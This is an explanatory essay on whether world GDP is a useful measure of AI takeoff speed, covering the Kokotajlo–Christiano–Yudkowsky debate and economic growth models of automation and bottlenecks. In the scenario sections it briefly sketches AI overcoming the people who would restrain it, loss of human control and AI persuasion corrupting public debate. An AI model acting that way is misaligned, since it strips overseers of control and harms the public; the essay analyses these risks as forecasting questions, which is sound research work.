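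Nearly nine months before that exchange, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care about GDP only as far as it helps them predict what he calls the point of no return, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when a developer deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it, or years earlier if less advanced AI has already sent events in a bad direction. He expects the loss to be gradual, so "day" is a simplification.

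The point of no return and faster GDP growth would both result from progress in AI. Each depends on AI having certain abilities and follows them after some delay. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to arrive together, because they would have to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

He adds that variance and uncertainty support his case, which is only partly right. Suppose the two dates have the same average, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of five years. They would fall within a year of each other only about 11% of the time, so GDP would be a poor guide to the point of no return. But the point of no return would still come first exactly half the time. The real dates would be less independent, since faster AI progress brings both forward. To show that the point of no return will probably come first, Kokotajlo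 needs reasons that specifically favor that order.

He gives several reasons why AI could become decisive before GDP moves. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI that costs a million dollars a day could guide a political faction long before it was cheap enough to do ordinary jobs. Accelerating the world economy may take years of designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, while political and military struggles can end sooner. Rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves and never sell the technology that could raise growth. Research tools might improve so quickly that by the time one generation has raised growth, a later one is already dangerous.

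Other routes don't need an AI with aims of its own. A company or government that dismisses the risks could use AI to win the public argument about them, or AI persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problem together. Kokotajlo also notes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. The commenter Vaniver replied that those actors are also trying to make the world richer, and Kokotajlo explained that by acceleration he meant annual growth of perhaps 9% or more. His claim could therefore hold even if AI doubled the normal growth rate to 6% before the point of no return.

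He later added Yudkowsky's regulatory argument to his list as another possibility, but he doesn't rely on it. He also accepts that Christiano's scenario is plausible.

Kokotajlo also sketches a dilemma for people who use GDP to measure takeoff. If the abilities that matter for power all arrive together, takeoff is probably sudden and GDP is irrelevant. If they arrive separately, the ones that threaten human control may come before or after the ones that raise growth. The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the abilities arrive separately but most of them are worth money. Economic use of AI would then grow for years before any dangerous combination of abilities arrived, and GDP would be a rough but usable warning.

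### Two scenarios that separate GDP from takeoff speed

Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by five features of the period before the point of no return: smaller failures come first, so people can learn from them; the leading AIs aren't all versions of one model; concern about the risk is widespread; many projects share in the progress; and the world is already changing in strange and important ways. He expects these features to correlate somewhat, but not very strongly, with slow takeoff as the doubling test defines it, and he describes a scenario for each kind of mismatch.

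In one scenario, AI products take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. By the time anyone builds an AGI that can cause a point of no return, weaker systems are already very profitable, many developers are competing, and the public is alarmed. The AGI needs much less time to overcome opposition than the earlier products need to spread, so people lose control while growth is still ordinary. Research then speeds up so much that when the older inventions reach the whole economy, far more powerful technology arrives with them.

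In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level AGI. The system costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, so hardly any business can afford to use it. It is still capable enough to get past the people who would restrain it. Its cost, a shortage of computing power and the remaining restrictions then slow its effect on the economy. The price would take ten years to fall to about $10 an hour if it halved every year, or three years if it fell tenfold every year.

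| | Products spread slowly | AGI is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Growth jumps from 3% to 300% | Doubles in four years, then in one |
| Doubling test | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
| Kokotajlo's definition | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |

In both scenarios the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, so whether the doubling test classifies the takeoff as fast or slow depends on what happens after it is too late to prevent the outcome. In the second scenario, a forecaster who correctly predicted a slow takeoff would still have been wrong to expect much warning.

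A similar confusion arose over *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado. One reader argued that the essay was about AI's effect on the economy, not how fast AI abilities would improve, so it was a reason to expect a slow takeoff with little economic effect rather than a sudden one. Another reader replied that under Christiano's definition, a takeoff without economic effects cannot be slow. The first reader then decided that the growth of AI abilities around human level was probably the more important question.

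Kokotajlo's definition is imprecise. Two people could agree on every event and still disagree about whether concern was widespread or whether control had already been lost. He accepts this, and would rather sharpen a definition that captures what matters than adopt a precise one that doesn't. Ofer, a commenter, proposed adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability while most influential actors think such an AI is very unlikely to be built within a year. Another commenter suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, which Kokotajlo thought a significantly better measure than world GDP but still not a great one.

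### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European expansion. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo reads the graph of world output as still roughly following its trend since antiquity at that point, with growth not really picking up until about 1850. He suggests that people outside Europe passed the point of no return before growth accelerated. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

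Christiano replied that growth was already remarkable by 1700. He measured it by population, a reasonable stand-in for output before industrialisation. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was high by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased roughly 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

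Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, which suggest that an observer might first have suspected a lasting change in 1700, after the conquests had happened. He agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total, but thought most of his argument still held under that measure. However, his own figures partly support Christiano. They imply that average growth more than doubled during the centuries of conquest, from about 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.27% between 1500 and 1700, even if nobody at the time could have been sure of it.

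Christiano then described a modern equivalent, in which US output might double in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would wait until the end of the second doubling to say that a new era had begun. Christiano said this would not surprise him, and he wondered whether he and Kokotajlo disagreed at all. Kokotajlo still thought wider gaps between growth and the point of no return were plausible, but he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported them less than he had believed. He had warned from the start against relying on the analogy, since it is unclear what in the history of empires corresponds to a failure to align AI.

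Matthew Barnett, another commenter, offered evidence on Kokotajlo's side. He cited *The Economics of Growth*, a textbook in which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring before they paid off, and may at first have reduced output and employment. If AI follows this pattern, growth could stay flat or dip while AI becomes much more capable. The earlier delays came from people reorganising their work around a new machine, so they are a better guide to AI that assists people than to AI that can do the reorganising.

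Christiano objected to the argument as a whole because he expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo called this objection helpful but not enough to change his position. He still thought the point of no return would probably come before GDP accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where it did.

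### What each argument requires

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that institutions can keep AI from transforming most industries in every large economy for as long as AI is useful but limited, and that they then fail completely against a superintelligence. Both can be true, because regulators can block businesses that seek their permission but cannot stop a superintelligence that acts without it. Still, a single large country that let AI run its factories could weaken the argument considerably. The shorter the time between useful AI and superintelligence, the less the argument depends on regulation, because even willing businesses would not have four years to put AI to use.

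Kokotajlo's argument holds even if institutions welcome AI everywhere, as long as AI threatens human control before it becomes cheap and widespread enough to raise world growth. Some of Christiano's own figures make that easier to imagine. He told his colleagues that by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI, hardware and software production and research would probably make up 10% to 20% of world output. If those industries grew from almost nothing to 20% of output while the rest of the economy stood still, world output would rise by 25%, far short of a doubling. For a four-year doubling to come first, AI would also have to greatly raise output in other industries.

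By late 2026, weaker AI had clearly entered the economy. Programmers used it routinely, leading AI developers had revenue running at tens of billions of dollars a year, and technology companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Much of this happened in software, where few uses need a permit, which is consistent with Cotra's reply. A strong version of Yudkowsky's claim, that institutions reject AI until it can overpower them, is now hard to defend.

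He never quite held that version, though. In 2021 he told Christiano that if he had to bet on an AI product's income jumping, he would choose a lightly regulated one such as Codex. He could also imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years, without AGI. He called AI spending and revenue in the trillions before the end "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By late 2026, spending had come much closer to that level than revenue had. As he expected, world growth had not visibly accelerated, but Christiano's view does not require acceleration while AI is still a small part of output.

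Yudkowsky also doubted that investment would go to the research that produces the decisive AI. He thought that AI might be an unusual prototype at the edge of a much larger field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor were, even if a trillion dollars went into other AI research. That now looks less likely than it did in 2021, because the most capable known systems come from the same companies and methods that attract most of the investment. He had allowed for the decisive AI coming from well-funded research, and expected that to end just as badly.

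These facts weaken Kokotajlo's argument less, because it doesn't require AI to be unprofitable. His scenario in which AI products spread slowly begins with weaker systems that are already lucrative, several competing developers and growing public concern, while world economic growth looks normal. That describes late 2026 fairly well, but it would also describe the first years of the slow takeoff that Christiano predicts.

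## The case that world output never doubles in a year

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to end ordinary economic growth, either by accelerating it or by killing everyone. Most economists instead forecast growth close to its usual rate for decades. In some of their models, growth speeds up a great deal, but output never doubles within a year. If it never does, takeoff is neither slow nor fast under the GDP definition.

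The main argument against world output ever doubling in a year is that bottlenecks would prevent it. AI may become extraordinarily good at some tasks, but if the economy also needs tasks that improve slowly, those tasks limit how much it can produce.

### How slow tasks limit output

Suppose an economy depends on two equally important groups of tasks, with half the workforce in each. If *a* is productivity in the first group and *b* is productivity in the second, output is:

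*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

When *a* and *b* are both 1, output is also 1. The table shows what happens if AI improves only the first group.

| *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

A tenfold improvement in the first group raises output by 82%, and all further improvements in that group together raise it by only another 10%. Output cannot more than double unless the second group improves too.

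Economists call tasks like these complements, because having plenty of one makes the others more valuable. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. In the formula above, σ is 0.5. At σ = 0, tasks cannot replace one another. At σ = 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another, and unlimited productivity in one group would make output unlimited.

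*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a general formula for how much automation can raise output. If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
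|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (a rough guess for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With that value, AI that did all cognitive work instantly and for free would raise GDP by less than 20%.

The history of computing supports this case. Jones (2026) points out in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that his phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer from the early 1970s. Yet information technology has made up only about 3% to 4.5% of US output since 1985, because prices fell about as quickly as quantities rose. If computing could easily have replaced other things, people would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

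### A single jump that counts as a fast takeoff

In the two-group example, suppose AI makes the first group almost infinitely productive within one year, after decades of 3% growth. Output roughly doubles, with ordinary progress in the second group making up any shortfall. No four-year doubling came first, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the doubling test. But growth then falls back to the second group's rate of improvement, perhaps 3% a year, and may stay there indefinitely.

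If the same jump took four years, it would count as neither a slow nor a fast takeoff. But it could happen within one year, so someone who is confident that bottlenecks will stop AI-driven growth shouldn't be equally confident that there will be no fast takeoff.

Doubling output requires AI to affect much of the economy. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinite productivity on some tasks doubles output only if those tasks make up about 80% of GDP when σ is 0.3, 50% when σ is 0.5, or 21% when σ is 0.75.

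These figures assume that people stay in their old jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let them move. In the two-group example, workers AI replaces in the first group would join the second and double its output, so total output would eventually quadruple. With σ at 0.5 and people still having to do a tenth of all tasks, output would rise tenfold if they stayed in their old jobs and a hundredfold if they moved. Jones and Tonetti's static calculation therefore understates the long-run gain. It is a better guide to a single year, since few people could retrain that quickly.

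### Economists' forecasts

The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over by the cost savings on those tasks. The total gain over ten years is about 0.7%, which would result if, for example, AI cut costs by 14% in tasks worth 5% of output. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Acemoglu considered most of the tasks open to AI to be of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both.

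*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and doubted longer forecasts of AI's effect on research. His estimate concerns the uses of AI that seemed realistic in 2024, so it is weak evidence about whether output will ever double in a year.

Others using broadly similar methods got larger estimates. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and that the OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 for the most exposed countries. Even an extra 1.3 points would raise 3% growth only to 4.3%, and output would still take more than 16 years to double.

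Karger and colleagues also ran a survey, which is more useful here because it asked economists to suppose that AI becomes very capable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was for US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections.

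The survey also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. These abilities count only if they are as cheap and reliable as human work. Even if all this happened, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate that doubles output in about 20 years.

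Few of the economists thought such progress absurd. On average, they gave a 61% chance to either the rapid scenario or a "moderate" one in which AI is an effective collaborator across many fields. They expected growth to be restrained by slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, an ageing population and political responses. But a median forecast of 3.5% is compatible with a real chance of much faster growth, and their forecasts varied much more in the rapid scenario than overall. The survey was also about the US rather than the world, though it would be hard for world output to double in a year if the US economy grew this slowly.

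### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti studied how quickly automation could overcome the weak links, their term for the tasks that limit output. In their model, machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. Automation helps produce new ideas, and new ideas lead to further automation, so growth is self-reinforcing.

The researchers based the model on US history since 1950. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's research tool list essential tasks in each industry and rate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They estimate that a machine's productivity at a task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than a person's. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth in the private business sector since then would have been at least 87% lower.

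If automation continues at the pace of the wider private sector, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: that people always do some tasks, that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and that machines eventually do everything. Growth over the next 75 years is nearly identical under all three. Under the second assumption, growth of income per person gradually rises to 19% a year. At that rate output takes about four years to double, so it never doubles in a single year.

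In their faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth is over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. In a later version, from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth is 13% by 2040.

The equations no longer describe anything real when output becomes infinite, but the path towards that point is informative. Jones and Tonetti explain the explosion with a simplified equation in which output *X* grows at a rate proportional to *X*^(Φ − 1), so each doubling takes 1/2^(Φ − 1) times as long as the previous one. They estimate Φ at about 2.06, which means each doubling takes slightly less than half as long as the one before. That is a slow takeoff, and the simplified equation would produce a fast one only if Φ exceeded 3.

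The estimates of past automation are the weakest part of the work. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. If automation proceeded at half the rate in ChatGPT's estimates, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The model's general finding, that growth can speed up for a long time before it explodes, is more reliable than any of its dates.

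### Machines, energy and regulation

A one-year doubling also requires people or robots to build things very quickly. Jones and Tonetti assume that the US invests 20% of its output each year, that its capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out annually. Investment therefore adds 8% to capital each year and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3%. Even if people invested all their output, capital would take about two years to double.

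If people invested 20% of output, each dollar of capital would have to produce roughly nine times as much as it does now for capital and output to double together every year. If they invested half of output, it would have to produce almost four times as much. AI could raise output per dollar of capital by running factories all night or designing cheaper equipment. A single one-year doubling might need little new capital if AI found much better uses for existing machines, but repeated doublings would need a great deal.

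Erdil and Besiroglu think investment delays are a plausible obstacle but are unlikely to prevent "explosive growth", which they define as at least 30% a year. They point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% and reached about 15% in its best years, so 30% would only double the record. Doubling output within a year would require 100% growth, nearly seven times the record.

Land and energy are less likely to stop a first doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that built-up land covers 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, there would be room for about six doublings.

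They also doubt that regulation would hold growth near its historical rate for decades, because AI could be so valuable commercially and militarily. They expect rules on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which countries have followed imperfectly, than like the strict regulation of nuclear power stations. Their main precedent is England's ban on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s.

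Preventing a one-year doubling is much easier than keeping growth ordinary. If AI could eventually raise output a hundredfold and regulation spread the gain evenly over 40 years, output would grow by 12% a year. That would transform the world, but output would still take about six years to double.

### AI that can do every task

Supporters of explosive growth reply that the weak links disappear if AI and robots can do everything people do. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that most economists implicitly treat AI as a tool for human workers. A business today can use its profits to build a second factory but not to create workers, and the factory adds little without them. If the business could build workers too, doubling everything would about double output, and the gains could pay for still more robots.

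Erdil and Besiroglu call this making labour "accumulable". They calculate that if an economy saves a fifth of its output, growth exceeds 30% when the computing power for one human-equivalent worker costs less than about $15,000. They get roughly that cost from hardware prices at the time and a common estimate of how much computation the brain performs. A one-year doubling requires a cost of roughly $4,000 by the same equations. They report that the price of computing power halves about every two and a half years, so reaching that cost would take about five more years.

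Their estimate of the brain's computation could easily be ten times too low, which would raise the cost to $150,000, and it leaves out the cost of a robot body. The equations also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1, so enough cheap AI workers can make up for any shortage of buildings, power lines and machines. At 30% growth, the economy's stock of machines and AI workers would be worth only two thirds of a year's output. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's view of weak links would reject an elasticity of 1 even if AI could do every human job, because physical capital would become the weak link.

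New ideas can also accelerate growth. When AI researchers make the economy more productive, it can support more AI researchers. But ideas also become harder to find, so the feedback might fade. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if the returns from expanding all the inputs that people can build and the returns from research add up to more than 1. They take the returns from research to be 0.32, based on an earlier study of the US economy, so the returns from inputs must exceed 0.68. If the returns from inputs are 1, meaning that twice the inputs produce twice the output, each doubling of output takes about 20% less time than the one before. Growth eventually becomes explosive, but the doubling time falls to one year gradually, so the takeoff is slow.

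Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They are not forecasting a one-year doubling, though. Output growing at 30% a year takes about two years and eight months to double, and it could grow at that rate for decades without ever doubling in a year.

They also explain why growth might speed up most at the end. When tasks are complements, the last ones to hold out restrain everything else, so automating them releases the most output. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do their tasks at almost no cost, people move to whatever tasks remain, and machines take over another 1% of the original tasks each year:

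| Share of tasks left to people | Growth that year |
|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 19% | 11% |
| Falls from 6% to 5% | 44% |
| Falls from 3% to 2% | 125% |

If automation stops permanently with 5% of tasks left, output has grown 400-fold without ever doubling in a year. If it continues, a one-year doubling starts less than two years later, and the takeoff counts as slow because output more than quadrupled in the preceding four years. In this example, whether a takeoff occurs at all depends on automating the last few per cent of tasks, although the world has changed greatly in either case.

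Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, also built GATE, a model that links investment in computing power to automation and growth. 80,000 Hours uses it as an example of a "slower" takeoff, in which robots and chip production accelerate the economy over 5 to 20 years and improvements in AI algorithms matter little.

### Whether automated research removes the bottlenecks

AI might invent ways around the tasks it cannot yet do. Aghion, Jones and Jones made an early version of this argument and found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. But the bottleneck argument also applies to research. Jones gives an example in a working paper: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

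*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines AI research itself and distinguishes improvements in what AI can do from improvements in how many automated researchers the same computing power can run. Without the second kind, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in standard growth models a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress. Progress also slows if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too gradually.

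*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds three possible shortages: human judgement about which research is worthwhile, computing power for experiments, and data. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas may progress only slightly faster than one with a thousand researchers. How much such a shortage matters again depends on how well other inputs can substitute for the scarce one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises another 2026 model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through tasks fast enough.

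Two other papers identify tasks that humans might always have to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that one is checking AI's work. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight will prevent a singularity (growth without limit). *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests that another is physical work. It shows that human labour survives even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price.

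These arguments are strong against unlimited growth but weak against a single doubling. If oversight made up 1% of the economy and everything else became infinitely productive, output could still rise sevenfold with σ at 0.3, or a hundredfold with σ at 0.5, under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Doubling within a year would require only part of that increase.

### The parameters in dispute

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The two sides choose different values for σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks in production, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.7 realistic for how readily consumers would replace human services with automated ones.

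Neither has a direct measurement of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study that estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti show that this elasticity differs from σ once businesses can respond to prices by automating more, so it is a poor guide to how easily one task can replace another.

The two sides do not differ greatly over how much work will always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic simulation, about 3% of tasks always do. Erdil and Besiroglu think customers might insist on human workers for 5% to 10% of tasks, but still expect enormous growth.

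The pace of automation probably matters more for the doubling test than either number. Suppose σ is only 0.3, people must always do 5% of tasks, and displaced workers move into those tasks as machines take over the rest. Output can still rise about 72-fold. If that increase is spread evenly over 40 years, output grows 11% a year. Over ten years, it grows 53% a year, and over six years, it slightly more than doubles every year.

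Robots are the most obvious source of disagreement about pace. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, that σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He reads Jones's slower simulation as implying that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference in timing accounts for nearly all of their disagreement about growth.

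That may be true of those two, but it doesn't explain the survey results. The survey's rapid scenario assumed very capable robots by 2030, and economists still forecast 3.5% growth. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The scenario allowed for slow adoption and for tasks that AI could not do, so the economists were not necessarily rejecting the growth models. They may have doubted that very capable AI would soon replace people in almost every job, a condition those models depend on.

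## How fast AI output must grow to skip the slower doubling

If AI takes over most kinds of work, world output could double within a year. Whether a four-year doubling comes first depends largely on how fast AI output, the part of world output that AI systems produce, has been growing.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that gradual technical progress can still produce a sudden rise in GDP. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a much slower-growing part driven by everything else. For years the AI part is too small to affect the total, but soon after it becomes large enough to matter, it overtakes the rest. The post's writer found it harder to draw a plausible graph in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. In his reply, Christiano put numbers on this two-part model and concluded that takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than about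 threefold a year.

### Adding AI output to everything else

Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is simply AI output plus everything else. Let everything else stay fixed at 1, and let AI output *A* grow by a factor *g* in each period of length *n*. Over one period the total goes from 1 + *A* to 1 + *gA*. It exactly doubles when

1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2).

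If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within one period, because it cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing part. If *g* is 3, the first such doubling starts when AI output equals all other output. If *g* is 5, it starts when AI output is a third of all other output.

At the start of that doubling, the total is 1 + 1/(*g* − 2). Four periods earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of *g*⁴, so the total was barely above 1. Takeoff is slow only if the total at least doubled over those four periods, which requires 1/(*g* − 2) to be at least about 1, so *g* can be at most about 3. Counting the AI output that existed four periods earlier lowers the boundary to 2.97. If everything else grows by 3% a year, the boundary in the 12/48-month version rises to about 3.2.

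The table shows one path on each side of the boundary, with everything else fixed at 100.

| Time | AI output, growing 2.5-fold a year | Total | AI output, growing fivefold a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the one-year doubling | 5 | 105 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 3 years before | 13 | 113 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 2 years before | 32 | 132 | 1.3 | 101 |
| 1 year before | 80 | 180 | 6.7 | 107 |
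| Start of the one-year doubling | 200 | 300 | 33 | 133 |
| End of the one-year doubling | 500 | 600 | 167 | 267 |

If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, total output almost triples in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows fivefold a year, total output rises by only a third in those four years, nearly all of it in the last year. Takeoff is then fast, even though AI output grows at a steady rate throughout.

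Christiano wrote "perfect complements" when he stated his result, but the arithmetic requires perfect substitutes. With perfect complements, more AI would add nothing to output unless human work also grew.

Someone who replied to him tried a simpler version, in which the value of AI doubles every year and takes world output from about $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. This is impossible in the additive model. If AI output doubles every year and is $100 trillion at the end of 2033, it was already $50 trillion at the start. World output would then have grown by only a third that year, from $150 trillion to $200 trillion.

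Christiano also disagreed that a slow takeoff is hard to picture. He thought he could list uses of AI worth trillions of dollars in total well before superintelligence, and that AI output would reach that level in five to ten years at current growth rates. If output triples every year, $1 billion becomes $1 trillion in a little over six years and $59 trillion in ten. Christiano suspected that people who find this implausible expect transformative AI in the 2020s, which would leave too little time for that growth.

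### The same growth can be slow at one interval and fast at another

Since *g* is the growth in one period, the annual growth needed for a fast takeoff depends on the period's length. In the 6/24-month version, AI output must roughly triple every half-year, which is about ninefold growth a year. In the version that compares an eight-year doubling with a two-year one, the period is two years, so growth of about 1.7-fold a year is enough.

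| Annual growth of AI output | 8-year and 2-year version | 12/48-month version | 6/24-month version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Slow | No one-year doubling | No six-month doubling |
| 2.5-fold | Fast | Slow | No six-month doubling |
| 3.5-fold | Fast | Fast | No six-month doubling |
| 5-fold | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| 10-fold | Fast | Fast | Fast |

If AI output grows fivefold a year, takeoff is fast in the 12/48-month version but slow in the 6/24-month version. In the 12/48-month version, *g* is 5, and total output rises only 1.33-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. In the 6/24-month version, *g* is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. With all other output fixed at 1, the first six-month doubling starts when AI output is 4.24 and the total is 5.24. Twenty-four months earlier, AI output was 0.17 and the total was 1.17, so the total has already risen about 4.5-fold.

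The six-month doubling begins about 19 months after the start of the one-year doubling, so the 24 months before it include the whole one-year doubling. That doubling is the jump that makes takeoff fast in the other version. Someone who chooses the shorter interval is asking about a later and more extreme stage of the same events.

If AI output grows threefold to fourfold a year, takeoff is fast under the 12/48-month definition, but GDP never doubles in six months because AI output itself takes at least that long to double. A forecaster who expects growth in this range should answer "fast" to the 12/48-month question and "neither" to the one that requires a six-month doubling.

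For any steady rate of AI growth, the rule is easiest to state using the time AI output takes to double and to triple. Takeoff is slow when *n* lies between those two times and fast when *n* is longer than the tripling time. At fivefold annual growth, AI output doubles in about five months and triples in about eight, so only intervals between five and eight months give a slow takeoff. (If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, intervals of six years or more do as well, because everything else then doubles within 24 years without any help from AI.)

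Christiano predicted a slow takeoff in both the 8-year and 2-year version and the 12/48-month version, but both cannot happen in the additive model if AI output grows at a steady rate. A slow takeoff in the 8-year and 2-year version requires AI output to grow between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold a year, or up to 1.9-fold if everything else grows by 3%, while one in the 12/48-month version requires more than twofold growth a year. For both predictions to hold, either AI's growth rate must change or AI and human work together must produce more than the sum of their separate outputs.

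### The quarter-time rule and hyperbolic growth

Takeoff is fast if a doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before it. In the additive model, this can happen only around the point where AI output catches up with all other output. After that, doubling times shrink more gradually and approach the doubling time of AI output.

Other growth paths have no such jump. In hyperbolic growth, output is proportional to (*T* − *t*)^(−*k*), where *t* is the date, *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output, and *k* is a positive constant. Output doubles when the time left until *T* shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/*k*). The next doubling starts with that much less time left, so it is shorter by the same factor. Takeoff is slow if this factor is at most 4, which requires *k* to be at least 1/2. With *k* equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With *k* equal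 to 1/3, each takes an eighth as long, and takeoff is fast at every interval. The threshold of 3 for Φ in Jones and Tonetti's simplified equation is the same condition in different notation.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of this curve with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. The constant *B*, which equals 1/*k*, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. His preferred estimate is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so *k* is about 1.8. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and makes the next doubling about a third shorter. A fast takeoff would require *B* to exceed 2, so that each doubling more than quadrupled the growth rate.

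Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. If the curve held exactly, a doubling that began in 2037 would take a little over three years, and the first one-year doubling would begin around 2044, after one that took about 18 months. *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* reached a similar result by laying a ruler on his graph, and found a doubling between about 2037 and 2040 on the median path. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

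The dates deserve little confidence. According to the same post, growth was faster than the model predicted before 1970 and has been slower since, so the predicted date of infinite output keeps moving back. Roodman treats infinite output as a paradox and suggests reading the projection as a sign that output may greatly increase, or that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries imply. The recent shortfall also affects the doubling test, because if output lags behind the curve for decades and then catches up, growth could change far more abruptly than it does on the curve.

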